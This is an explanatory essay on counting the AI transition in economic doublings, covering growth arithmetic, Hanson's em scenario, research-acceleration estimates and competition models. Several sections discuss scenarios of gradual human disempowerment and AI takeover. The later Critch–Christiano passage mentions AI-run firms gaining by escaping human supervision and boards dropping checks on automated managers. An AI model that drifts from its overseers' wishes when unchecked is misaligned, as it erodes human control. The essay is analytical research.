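# Measuring the AI transition in economic doublings rather than calendar years

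## What does it mean to measure a transition in economic doublings?

An economic doubling is a twofold rise in an economy's total output. Economists usually ask how many years a doubling takes. Some people who write about the future of artificial intelligence instead use doublings as a unit of duration, asking how many times the world economy will double while AI systems take over most of the work that people now do. They do this because AI might make the economy grow many times faster than it does today. Five years could then bring as much economic change as several decades of the last century did and, some of them argue, as much competition.

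Any period of growth can be measured in years or in doublings of economic output. Worldometer's *Global Real GDP (Infation Adjusted, "Constant") 1960-2023*, which lists World Bank figures by year, shows that world output grew fourfold between 1962 and 2000. That period lasted 38 years, or two doublings. Now suppose that AI systems go from running a tenth of the economy to running nine tenths of it, and that output again grows fourfold in the meantime. This transition is two doublings long whether it takes 38 years, five years or two. If it takes two years, someone told its length in years will picture a sudden break, while someone told its length in doublings may picture a period like 1962 to 2000.

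### Output, growth rate and doubling time

Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), which Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* defines as the total value added from producing goods and services each year. Real output is GDP with inflation taken out, so that a rise in prices alone does not count as growth. The growth rate, g, is the yearly percentage rise in real output. If g stays the same, output after t years equals initial output times (1 + g)^t. Setting that equal to twice the initial output and solving for t gives

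doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a period with a known start and end, the count is

number of doublings = log₂(final output / initial output)

where log₂ gives the power of two that yields the ratio. A fourfold rise is two doublings, an eightfold rise is three, and a rise of one half is about 0.58.

The doubling-time formula assumes a constant growth rate, which is a poor assumption for a period in which growth is supposed to take off. The count of doublings needs only the two levels of output and works for any path between them. Doublings also add up. Ten years at 3.5% growth make half a doubling, three further years at 30% make another 1.1, and the thirteen years together make 1.6. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate works well at 3.5% and badly at high rates: at 100% it gives 0.7 years, when the true answer is one.)

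Tobias Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, a post on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls time counted this way economic time. He takes the world economy to double about every 20 years, which means growth of about 3.5% a year. One year of economic time is then 3.5% of growth, however long that growth takes on the calendar. Forty years of economic time are two doublings, so the economy quadruples. The calendar length depends entirely on how fast the economy is growing:

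| Yearly growth | One doubling | Two doublings (40 economic years) | Economic years in one calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20.1 years | 40.3 years | 1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 7.6 |
| 100% | 1 year | 2 years | 20.1 |

Only the top row resembles any growth on record. In the World Bank series from 1962 to 2023, the world economy grew fastest in 1964, at 6.6%. The case for taking the other rows seriously is theoretical. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth if capital can substitute for labour. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, which would raise output again.

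### How long does a doubling take today?

Baumann's 20-year doubling time is still about right by one measure of world output. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Those rates imply doubling times of 20, 23 and 21 years. The World Bank (2026) puts growth lower, at 2.9% for 2025 and a forecast 2.5% for 2026, which imply doubling times of 24 and 28 years.

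Most of the gap comes from how the two institutions weight countries. The World Bank (2026) weights them by GDP at market exchange rates and average 2010–19 prices, according to the notes to its growth tables. The IMF's headline figure uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in a poor country than in a rich one. This gives more weight to poorer countries, which are growing faster. The IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world growth in 2025 as 3.4% on the headline measure and 2.9% at market exchange rates. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% that year, and advanced economies by 1.9%.

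Other authors say that the world economy doubles every 15 years, a figure that comes from Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The paper fits curves to estimates of world output going back two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong. One of its models treats world output as a sum of four exponentials, each growing at its own steady rate. The term that has dominated since 1903 doubles every 15 years, and the fitted curve ends in 2000. Hanson repeated the figure for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, and it has circulated since.

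A doubling time of 15 years was a fair description of the world economy in the decades after the Second World War, but it is too short for the present. In the World Bank series, the doubling that began in 1962 took about 15 years, and the one that ended in 2023 took about 24. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and since 1973 global growth has exceeded that rate only in 1976 and in 2021, the year of the rebound from the pandemic.

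This matters for anyone who counts in economic years. Forty of them mean a fourfold rise in output if a doubling takes 20 years, but more than a sixfold rise if it takes 15, and only about a threefold rise if it takes 24. A count of doublings does not have this problem, because it contains no assumption about today's growth rate. (It still depends on how one adds up countries, and on whether output is a sensible thing to count at all.)

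Hanson also used doublings to compare eras. In the model he prefers, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years. The unit is appealing because it shows a similarity between eras of very different calendar lengths: hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had gone through at least 9.2 by the time he wrote.

There is little reason to think that each era of growth lasts for a fixed number of doublings. Hanson tried using this assumption to forecast the next era. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as either of the two eras before it, much faster growth would have begun in 1976 or 1996, but it did not. The sample is tiny, and for most of the period DeLong had to infer output from rough estimates of population. The doubling is still useful here as a unit of measurement.

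### Physical, economic and political time

Baumann proposed economic time as one of three clocks. Physical time is what an ordinary clock or calendar measures. He doubts that physical time is the most relevant quantity, because he is interested in how much happens during the transition. In his example, the world generally moves 20 times faster by the time powerful AI arrives, perhaps because people have learned to run copies of human brains on computers. The transition would then take far fewer calendar years, but just as much would happen in it.

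Political time adjusts for social change instead of growth. Ten years of political time contain ten times as much change in the relative power of individuals, institutions and values as an average year does now. Baumann offers no statistic for this, and it is hard to think of a good one. He also raises a problem with the arithmetic in a footnote. If power shifts steadily in one direction, that much change would take ten ordinary years. If power drifts back and forth like a random walk, the typical net change grows only with the square root of time, so the same change would take a hundred ordinary years.

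Baumann is not convinced that economic growth is a good proxy for political change, so economic and political time may not agree. He thinks political change might lag behind a sudden acceleration in growth, and that an economic collapse could bring a great deal of political change. He guesses that the transition could be quite fast in physical time and much slower in economic or political time. This distinction is useful because people who disagree about whether an AI "takeoff" will be fast or slow may be using different measures of time.

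### Where the transition begins and ends

They may also be timing different events. Much of the older debate timed the transition from "human-level" AI to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at every intellectual task. Baumann objects to that starting point because AI systems have a different profile of strengths from people. When he wrote, they were already superhuman at chess and Go but lacked common sense. If the profile stays that uneven, AI will have far outstripped people at nearly everything else by the time it matches them at their last remaining strength, so human-level AI in this sense would come near the end of the transition.

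He suggests using AI's share of the economy instead. The transition begins when autonomous AI systems account for, say, 10% of world economic activity and ends when they account for 90%. The 50% mark could serve as a definition of human-level AI, though he admits this would be an unusual use of the term. Defining the transition this way has the advantage of not assuming what powerful AI will look like, since it applies equally to a single dominant system and to millions of modest ones spread through ordinary firms.

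AI's share is hard to measure. Baumann would count only systems that make their own decisions in some relevant sense, but the line between these and ordinary software or automation is blurry. When people and AI systems work on the same product, someone has to divide the credit between them. AI could also reach a large share by doing new things, without displacing people from what they already do. If capable systems exist but nobody deploys them, the measured share stays low, and for that case Baumann suggests asking what share AI *could* take over. These ambiguities are probably still smaller than those in "human-level".

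The end points of a transition have to be chosen before its length can be measured, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI's share rises from 10% to 50% over ten years, while the economy grows at 3.5% a year, and then from 50% to 90% over three more years, while it grows at 30% a year. The transition lasts thirteen years, or 1.6 doublings, if it starts at 10%, but only three years, or 1.1 doublings, if it starts at 50%. Two people who agree about every event can therefore report calendar lengths that differ by a factor of more than four.

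Baumann suggests checking whether the transition is speeding up by comparing the climb from 10% to 50% with the climb from 50% to 90%. In the same example, the first climb takes ten years and the second takes three, so the transition speeds up in calendar time. Measured in doublings, however, it slows down, from 0.5 to 1.1, because the economy grows more in those three years than in the previous ten. A claim that the transition accelerated must therefore specify both the unit of time and the end points.

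The measured length of the transition also depends on which endpoint is used. Baumann considers ending it when the distribution of power among agents and values stops changing, if it ever does. That could mean one agent in permanent control, human extinction, or a lasting balance among many parties. He thinks this could come centuries after AI becomes powerful, especially when measured in economic or political time, though some people expect it to follow almost immediately.

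### When output does not grow

Economic time works only while the economy grows, as Baumann notes. At zero growth, ln(1 + g) is zero and the doubling time is undefined. Just above zero, the doubling time is very long. At 0.1% growth a year, a doubling takes almost 700 years, so a fifty-year transition would last 0.07 doublings and look nearly instantaneous.

Economic time runs backwards when output falls. In the World Bank series, world output fell in two years, 2009 and 2020. The 2020 fall was 2.9%, so that year counts as about minus 0.85 years of economic time, even though a lot happened in it. Baumann sets temporary dips aside, which is reasonable over a long period. By the end of 2021, output was 3.3% above its 2019 level, so 2020 and 2021 together come to a little under one economic year.

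If AI's share of the economy rose from 10% to 90% during a lasting depression that cut output by a fifth, the formula would give the transition a length of minus 0.3 doublings. That number correctly reflects the fall in output, but a duration can't be negative, so the transition would have to be measured in calendar time instead.

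## Why might decades of competition fit into a few years?

The case for counting in doublings rests largely on an argument about competition. New ways of producing things have displaced old ones before, but slowly by the standards of a human life. The switch from hunting to farming took a few millennia and the switch from farming to industry took a few centuries, as Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum. Nobody lived through more than a small part of either. The argument for thinking that AI could be different goes like this:

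1. AI makes the economy grow many times faster than it does today.
2. Competitors displace one another through growth, investment and replacement. Firms that do well expand, investors move money towards them, and managers replace old equipment and staff. All of this happens sooner in a faster economy, so displacement speeds up too.
3. Human lives and careers do not get shorter, and neither do most of the procedures by which people make decisions together.
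4. Therefore a displacement that used to be spread over generations can begin and end within one career.

Suppose AI-run firms take over an industry in the time the economy takes to double twice, and a legislature needs four years, whatever the growth rate, to pass a law about the takeover and bring it into force. If the economy grows at 3.5% a year, the takeover lasts 40 years and the law takes effect a tenth of the way through. At 30% growth, the takeover lasts just over five years and the law takes effect three quarters of the way through. At 100% growth, the takeover lasts two years and the law takes effect two years after it has finished.

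To say the takeover takes two doublings is to assume the second premise. If faster growth benefited AI-run and human-run firms equally, neither would gain on the other.

### Hanson's forecast of the next era

The argument goes back to Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has worked on versions of it since the late 1990s. In IEEE Spectrum, he argued that machines that could replace human workers would speed up growth. Factories can make machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has also long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker would fall at that rate too. Wider use of computers would then lead to further improvements in them. Hanson thinks machines would only need to do most important mental tasks as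 well as people do, without being superintelligent.

Hanson extrapolates his numbers from earlier eras of growth. In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he expects the world economy to enter a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. The economy would then double every few months or faster, and another speed-up might follow within a year or two. He describes a more abrupt change in IEEE Spectrum, where the economy starts doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change and might then grow a millionfold in two more years. A millionfold is twenty doublings, twice as many as he counted in the whole industrial era up to 2008. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future economy of copied human minds, he calls such forecasts "clearly fantastic predictions" based on poorly understood patterns in a few data points. He also complained on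 his blog that the opening of the magazine article was bolder than his draft, where he had written only that a new discontinuity "may" come.

The decade-long transition fits a pattern Hanson sees in the switches to farming and to industry, each of which took much less time than the old economy needed to double. If the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, the next switch should take less than 15 years. The pattern is real, but it is based on only two cases.

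The same history gives less clear evidence about what happens to people. Hanson says those who adopted the new ways quickly marginalised those who kept to the old. But many early farmers were foragers who had switched, and nearby countries shared widely in the gains from English industry. People could join the winning side, and they became better at doing so with each transition. Hanson expects the next transition to break this trend, because the descendants of only a tiny fraction of people would dominate the new society. In any case, joining would be harder in a fast transition, since people need time to retrain or raise children who do something else.

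### An era that lasts a year or two

*The Age of Em* describes what such an economy might be like. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to think and work as that person would. In Hanson's scenario, a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles about once a month. He expects the era to last only a year or two on the calendar, though it may feel like several millennia to the ems, and something stranger may follow it.

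Ems can keep up with this economy because they are fast. A career of a hundred years takes a typical em about five weeks of calendar time, or roughly one doubling, so what it learns when young stays useful until it retires. Humans, by contrast, must all retire quickly, according to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, though as a group they are rich and getting richer. They live on their investments, far from the em cities, and most of them have much less influence over the world than before. In Hanson's scenario, the whole era would fit into a small part of one human career.

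### More change inside one lifetime

Hanson stated the point about lifespans most directly in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, later reprinted in a post as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared that machines far more capable than people would pursue other goals and destroy what people value. Hanson answered that this fear has little to do with machines. He argued that humanity's power has grown faster in each era, and that people's values have changed faster when their power did. If lifespans stay the same or lengthen, each person sees more change in both power and values. Older generations then have to share the world with younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. He extended Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument to future generations by quoting them with "descendants" in place of "machines"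 and "AI".

By his doubling times, the economy grew by about 6% over eighty years in the farming era. At the 15-year doubling time he gives for industry, it grows about fortyfold in eighty years. If it doubled every month, it would grow that much in just over five months.

Readers who discussed the reply thought it made the problem sound too ordinary. One pointed out that human generations have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Another said that ems would start out with human values because they are copies of human brains, but that someone has to work out how to give values to other kinds of AI. These are good objections to treating AI systems as just another generation, but they don't refute the claim that faster change means more change within each lifetime. The argument about competition depends on only that part of the reply.

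### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) arrive at a similar speed-up without using Hanson's eras. They estimate how fast the world's research effort would grow if AI supplied most of it, then how much technology would improve as a result. They define a century of progress as what the next hundred years would bring if technology kept improving at the rate of the last hundred.

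Human research effort, counting both the number of researchers and their productivity, grows by at most about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing much faster. The computing power for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the work models could do with a given amount of computing was growing about tenfold. Together, these would let the number of AI researchers of the same quality grow about 25-fold a year.

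MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, comparing 2,400% a year with 4%. Measured by doubling times, the ratio is about 80, since human research effort doubles in about 18 years and AI research effort in under three months. AI's faster growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the research. Once AI does as much as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades, total effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

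More research does not bring proportionally more progress, and the authors allow for this with a standard equation from growth economics:

yearly growth of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for people working at the same time partly duplicating one another's work. The exponent of −2.4 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 1.25% a year. For technology to improve ten times faster straight away, effort has to jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Over ten years, that multiplies research effort by about 620.

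| | Yearly growth in research effort | Growth over ten years | Progress in those ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, past trend | 4% | 1.5-fold | 10 years' worth |
| Needed for a century in a decade | about 100% | 600-fold or more | 100 years' worth |
| Conservative AI scenario | fivefold | 10 million-fold | over 300 years' worth |

The conservative scenario starts when AI research effort matches human effort. It assumes that a shortage of power has stopped companies from scaling up training, that AI does not speed up its own improvement, and that the other trends slow by about 30%.

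Ten million is far above 600, but the size of the margin depends on the equation. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and sequential experiments, which extra thinking may do little to speed up. A footnote in the paper uses a formula in which the return to extra researchers falls much more steeply. With that formula, the same ten-million-fold increase makes technology improve only about thirteen times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and the paper concedes that the case is no longer clear. It still predicts a century's worth of progress in a decade, partly because fast progress in fields like mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere. That would be a century of progress on average, but it might do little to speed up competition among farms or builders.

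The estimate also concerns technology rather than output. In the authors' equation, a century of progress makes technology about 3.5 times better. Output would rise further if AI workers and machines multiplied at the same time. The estimate therefore supports the premise that growth would speed up, but it does not show how often the economy would double.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give the clearest version of the premise that people do not speed up, which they call "asymmetric acceleration". If every process in history sped up by the same factor, the same events would happen sooner and nothing else would change. But it is hard to make people think, learn or deal with one another any faster, and many institutions run on rigid schedules. To illustrate an uneven speed-up, they imagine that technology changed as much as it did over the last century, but people were awake for only an hour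 and forty minutes a day. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar case about AI that speeds up its own development. Law, regulation and democratic procedures might fall behind, and political elites might gain a temporary surge of power that they could use to capture institutions. Moving workers between jobs might also cost more the faster the change happens, as some economists think it did when Chinese imports surged into rich countries.

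### Competitive pressure without a timetable

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could outcompete humans and replace them step by step, eroding human influence without any sudden takeover. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that let AI make more of their decisions. A human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, while another copy of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it. People who expect AI to take over a job will also put less effort into learning it, which makes the replacement more likely. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments.

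Kulveit and colleagues think regulators may adapt more slowly than AI spreads, and they point out that the delay would favor AI over human workers. Firms that employ people have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Until the rules catch up, a firm can save money by replacing people even where AI is no better at the work.

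"Gradual" in the paper means step by step, so a gradual process can still be fast. The authors give no timetable of their own. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 40% chance that humanity will cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to human extinction, but they do not adopt his dates. They come closest to discussing speed when they write about culture. AI could produce and test new ideologies and forms of propaganda much faster than people do, leaving societies less time to build resistance to the harmful ones.

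The paper does not assume faster growth. Firms could replace people one decision at a time while the economy grew at 3.5% a year, and people would still lose influence. The growth rate affects how many years people would have in which to notice and object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for not working out the social processes they rely on. The criticism is fair about speed, because nobody can estimate how long a displacement will take without knowing how quickly one kind of firm gains on the other.

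### Ten months or ten centuries?

Suppose the economy doubles ten times in ten months. Two people who agree on the numbers could still disagree about how much time humanity has to respond. One might conclude that it has ten months. The other might say that ten doublings is about as much growth as the whole industrial era has had, so there will be plenty of time for problems to show up and for society to adjust.

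In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers critics who thought the em era would be too short to be worth studying. An em fits a career of a century or more into one economic doubling, so ten doublings contain at least ten centuries of experience, which is enough for a great deal of cultural and social change. Baumann makes a more general point, guessing that the transition could be slower in economic time than on the calendar. He does not say that this is good news, but others might find it reassuring, since a long transition sounds like one that people can steer.

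The alarming conclusion requires that human lives and procedures keep their present length and that displacement speeds up with growth. If displacement didn't speed up, people would still have decades. The reassuring conclusion requires that whoever has to adapt speeds up with the economy. Ems do, because they are fast in Hanson's scenario. An ordinary person gets ten months of experience from those ten doublings, and so does a parliament of ordinary people.

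Hanson expected ems to arrive first because, at past rates of progress, he thought building human-level AI by other means would take two to four centuries. The progress of language models has made that estimate look very poor. If the fast workers are not copies of people, it is much less clear that centuries of their activity could replace centuries of human experience. Their activity would still produce evidence, because firms would launch products and make mistakes at the pace of the economy, so problems might appear after a certain number of doublings rather than years. But people would need calendar time to understand the evidence and act on it, unless they left that to AI as well.

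More experience also means more chances for something to go wrong. In a criticism of *The Age of Em*, Econlib (2016) argues that a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation adds up to a very high risk in each human generation. At a thousand times human speed, an em generation of 25 years' experience would last about nine days. If each one brought a 0.1% chance of war, the chance of war would be 63% over 25 calendar years, and between 4% and 8% over the one or two years that Hanson gives the em era.

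Hanson has a reassuring argument that applies to ordinary people, but it depends on how many calendar years the transition takes. In his 2023 post he writes that a transition of roughly a decade leaves plenty of time for standard software testing to reveal AI systems that do not behave as their owners want. In a 2019 interview, which the research group AI Impacts summarised in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he similarly said that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late, and that it made sense to wait for them before spending heavily on the problem. This could be right if the transition takes ten years, but it is harder to believe if the transition takes two years and a new law takes four.

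## Does competitive selection speed up when the economy does?

How long a takeover lasts depends on the growth advantage, which is the difference between the yearly growth rates of the two competing types. The economy's growth rate alone does not determine it. If every firm's yearly growth rate rose by 60 percentage points, the economy would grow much faster, but the differences between firms would stay the same and takeovers would last as long as before. If every firm's growth rate were instead multiplied by twenty, the differences would also be twenty times larger, and a takeover that used to last two centuries would last ten years.

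### How long a takeover lasts

Divide the economy into AI-run firms with total output A and human-run firms with total output H, growing at constant rates g_A and g_H. (These are continuous rates, so output that doubles every 20 years grows at ln 2 / 20, or 3.47% a year.) After t years,

A/H = (initial A/H) × e^((g_A − g_H)t)

so the logarithm of the ratio rises by g_A − g_H every year. The ratio is 1/9 when AI-run firms have 10% of output and 9 when they have 90%. It has to rise 81-fold in between, which gives

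years from 10% to 90% = ln 81 / (g_A − g_H) = 4.39 / (g_A − g_H)

An advantage of 10 percentage points a year leads to a takeover in 44 years. The AI-run share follows an S-shaped curve and reaches 50% halfway through.

Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, gives the general version, called replicator dynamics, for any number of competing innovations. An innovation gains share whenever it grows faster than the average of its rivals. Fisher and Pry's 1971 model of one technology replacing another is a model of the same kind. Metcalfe stresses that the neat S-curve appears only with two innovations and constant growth rates. If the rates vary, each year's advantage still adds to a running total, and the takeover is complete when the total reaches 4.39.

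The formula also lets us calculate a new type's advantage from the length of its takeover. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, uses it to compare how fast innovations spread. Cars took 12 years to replace horses on American roads, measured from 10% to 90%, which corresponds to an advantage of 37 percentage points a year. He collected 265 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States, which took 41 years on average. The most common durations were between 15 and 30 years, which correspond to advantages of 15 to 29 points a year. The sample includes only innovations that succeeded, and Grubler notes that most inventions never spread, so it is weak evidence of how large an advantage a new type usually has.

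### Three ways the advantage could change

Take a much smaller advantage than those. Human-run output doubles every 20 years, and AI-run output grows half as fast again, doubling every 13.3 years. The advantage is 1.73 points a year and the takeover lasts 254 years. What happens to that figure when growth speeds up depends on which growth rates rise, and by how much:

| | Human-run output doubles every | AI-run output doubles every | Time from 10% to 90% | Doublings of the whole economy |
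|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 years | 13.3 years | 254 years | 15.8 |
| Both rates rise twentyfold | 1 year | 8 months | 12.7 years | 15.8 |
| Both rates rise, advantage stays at 1.73 points | 1 year | 356 days | 254 years | 257 |
| Only AI-run firms speed up | 20 years | 1 year | 6.7 years | 3.5 |

When both rates rise twentyfold, the takeover is twenty times shorter on the calendar and exactly as long in doublings. The reason is easy to see in the formula for the last column:

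doublings of the whole economy = 3.17 × (g_A + g_H) / (g_A − g_H)

where 3.17 is log₂ 9. Multiplying both growth rates by the same number leaves the result unchanged. Under this assumption the economic doubling is a natural unit for a competitive transition, and anyone who says that decades of competition will fit into a few years is usually relying on it, knowingly or not.

If the advantage stays at 1.73 points, faster growth doesn't shorten the takeover; it would still take 254 years. At that growth rate, the economy would double 257 times in that period and end up about 10^77 times larger, which is physically absurd. Growth would have to slow down long before the takeover finished.

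The last row is the fastest in calendar time. Output grows by 13% in the first year and by 83% in the last, because the fast-growing AI-run firms make up more and more of the total. Their takeover speeds up the economy, and does not need a faster economy to speed it up.

### Why the cause of faster growth matters

A model of investment helps to show when each row applies. Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, starts from an earlier model by Peterka, in which the owners of each kind of plant expand by reinvesting their own profits. Their growth rate is then

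growth rate = (price − unit cost) / capital needed per unit of output

Suppose it takes $5 of capital to produce one unit a year, and AI-run firms produce each unit for 10 cents less than human-run firms. AI-run firms then grow 2 percentage points a year faster (10 cents divided by $5). If strong demand raises the price by 50 cents, both types grow 10 points faster and the advantage is still 2 points. If the capital needed falls from $5 to 50 cents, both growth rates rise tenfold and the advantage rises to 20 points. So a boom shortens the takeover if it comes from cheaper machines, but not if it comes from higher profit margins. If only AI-run firms can use the cheaper machines, only their growth speeds up.

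The growth that Hanson and others expect from AI comes from producing workers in factories, so it looks more like growth from cheap machines than from high profit margins. Human-run firms could buy many of the same machines, but they would still need people to make the decisions, and the supply of people would not grow any faster. An outcome between the second and fourth rows of the table therefore seems more plausible than a fixed advantage.

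Peterka's model suits an economy whose industries finance themselves, as under central planning. Spinrad built alternatives for market economies, where outside investors supply the capital. In the version he preferred, a new technology can gain share when somebody builds a plant, either to expand or to replace an old one. The speed of the takeover is then proportional to the industry's growth rate plus its replacement rate. Suppose 2.5% of plant needs replacing each year, the figure Spinrad used for electricity generation. If growth rises from one doubling every 20 years to one every year, growth is twenty times as fast but the takeover is only about twelve times as fast.

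Faster growth can also change which type wins. In one of Spinrad's calculations with Peterka's model, a type of power plant with high capital costs and low running costs slowly gained share in a stagnant industry. When the industry grew by about 5% a year, it lost share to a plant that was cheaper to build, because expansion is harder to self-finance when each new plant costs more. AI-run firms with large bills for chips and power stations might face a similar handicap. Spinrad doubted that such a reversal would happen in a market economy, where fast-growing industries usually find it easy to raise capital. He also made up his numbers to see how the models behave, and warned that nobody had properly checked the models against real industries.

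### The ninefold floor

The economy's growth rate limits how quickly growth alone can displace anyone. Suppose human-run output starts at 90 units out of 100 and never falls. For its share to drop to 10%, total output must grow at least ninefold, to 900 units, which takes 3.17 doublings. That is at least 63 years at one doubling every 20 years, a little over eight years at 30% annual growth, and just over three years at one doubling a year. Most of this growth comes late in the transition. The AI-run share can rise from 10% to 50% while the economy grows 1.8-fold, but going from 50% to 90% takes another fivefold increase.

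If AI-run firms grow from a tenth to nine tenths of the economy in only two doublings, human-run output shrinks in absolute terms. Total output rises from 100 to 400 units, while human-run output falls from 90 to 40, a drop of 56%. People wouldn't necessarily be poorer, since they might own the AI-run firms.

The floor disappears if human-run output can fall. Even without growth, human-run firms might go bankrupt, be seized, or hand their decisions over to AI. In the last case, the same factory with the same output would count as human-run one year and AI-run the next.

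Grubler describes a medieval example of this kind of switching. The Cistercians, a reforming order of monks, spread across Europe mostly by founding new monasteries. But in 1147 they also gained existing ones, when the Benedictine monastery of Savigny submitted to Cistercian rule together with all its daughter houses.

Most of the technological takeovers in Grubler's collection must have fallen below the floor too. They took 15 to 30 years, which is only 0.75 to 1.5 doublings for an economy that doubles every 20 years. Unless the market for the new technology and the old one together grew much faster than the economy, people must have cut back on the old one. Millions of horses disappeared from the roads within three decades, rather than remaining as a small share of much heavier traffic.

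Grubler suspects that cars took 12 years to replace horses because a working horse lasted about as long as a car, ten to twelve years. Catalytic converters later also took 12 years to spread through the American car fleet. If people replace old equipment only when it wears out, part of the takeover depends on calendar time rather than economic growth. Suppose a tenth of the old equipment wears out each year, and every buyer chooses the new kind. The old kind then falls from 90% to 10% of all equipment in 16 years if the economy doubles every 20 years, and in 2.8 years if it doubles every year. Growing twenty times faster makes the takeover only six times faster. Measured in doublings, the takeover lengthens from 0.8 to 2.8, because less of the old equipment wears out during each doubling.

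### How big is the advantage of ignoring people?

Some AI-run firms might spend part of their income on what people want, or keep people in charge of important decisions, while others might do neither. If the firms that do neither grow much faster, competition could eliminate the firms that serve people, even after AI runs nearly everything.

Critch and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, disagreed about the size of this advantage in a public discussion of Critch's stories about automated companies. Christiano accepted that competition pushes firms to invest heavily, but argued that an owner who cares about people can invest just as heavily and decide later what to do with the proceeds. He thought preserving human values would reduce growth very little, even over cosmic timescales, and cited an argument by Carl Shulman, another writer on advanced AI. Critch agreed that supporting humans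 would take very few resources in the long run. But he thought ignoring human values could still bring large gains early on, when many AI-run organisations are competing, and that entities interested only in power might win before anyone agreed to restrain them.

Shulman imagines two civilisations that spread through space from neighbouring stars. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other, which he calls the Locusts, wants only to expand. The first civilisation can copy the Locusts' strategy, sending out probes as fast as possible and using the resources for happy lives only after it has claimed the most distant galaxies it can reach. Its probes have to carry instructions for what to do at the end, which Shulman guesses might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the first civilisation would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled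 ten billion light years.

Even a handicap that small would be decisive in an endless race. Shulman replies that this race ends, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. He also expects error-correcting codes to stop the instructions from mutating as they pass from probe to probe. Hanson accepts the reasoning in a comment but points out that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control to compete ruthlessly for so long and then stop.

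The argument works well for goals that can wait, but people still need food during the transition. Some values also restrict how an organisation may compete, which puts it at a disadvantage from the start. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Joe Carlsmith tried to isolate the hardest version of this problem, in which good values are inherently less competitive.

Much of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano disappears once the cost is specified. Suppose two groups of AI-run firms start with equal incomes and grow by reinvesting them, but one also pays a fixed amount each year to support people. If the payment takes half of its income at first, the paying group starts out growing half as fast as its rival. As its income grows, the payment takes a smaller share, and its growth rate approaches its rival's. In the long run it stays one doubling behind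 and keeps a third of their combined output. If the payment took 90% of its income at first, it would end up 3.3 doublings behind and keep 9%. A fixed cost slows the group most at the start, as Critch says, but never drives its share to zero.

The result is different if the group spends a constant fraction of its income on people, perhaps because they expect to share in the growth. It then grows more slowly for ever, and its share does go to zero. The time this takes depends on the fraction:

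| Share of income spent on people | Doublings of the whole economy while the rival goes from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 631 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 50% | 9.5 |

Over the nine or so doublings of the industrial era, a group that spent 1% of its income on people would have lost almost none of its position, while a group that spent half could have lost most of it. These handicaps are also proportional to growth, so in a faster economy they do the same damage in fewer years but after the same number of doublings.

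Keeping people in charge is a different kind of disadvantage, because human decisions take calendar time. If an investment has to wait a week for approval, its owner gives up about 0.07% of growth when the economy doubles every 20 years, and 1.3% when it doubles every year. Critch imagines this sort of pressure leading company boards to drop their checks on automated managers. Christiano replied that an AI system that drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is misaligned, and that better alignment would remove most of the advantage. That seems right for systems that exploit a lack of supervision, but better alignment wouldn't speed up a board that insists on deciding for itself.

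In the same discussion, Shulman argued that a few governments might be able to accept a large handicap. They are so far ahead of smaller rivals that they could give up some growth and keep their lead, and they would have good reason to do so if their AI advisers warned them of extinction. He added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries catch up before the leading powers could stop them. Critch was less confident about the leading powers themselves. He gave at least a 10% chance to a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out.

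### How strongly do markets select between firms?

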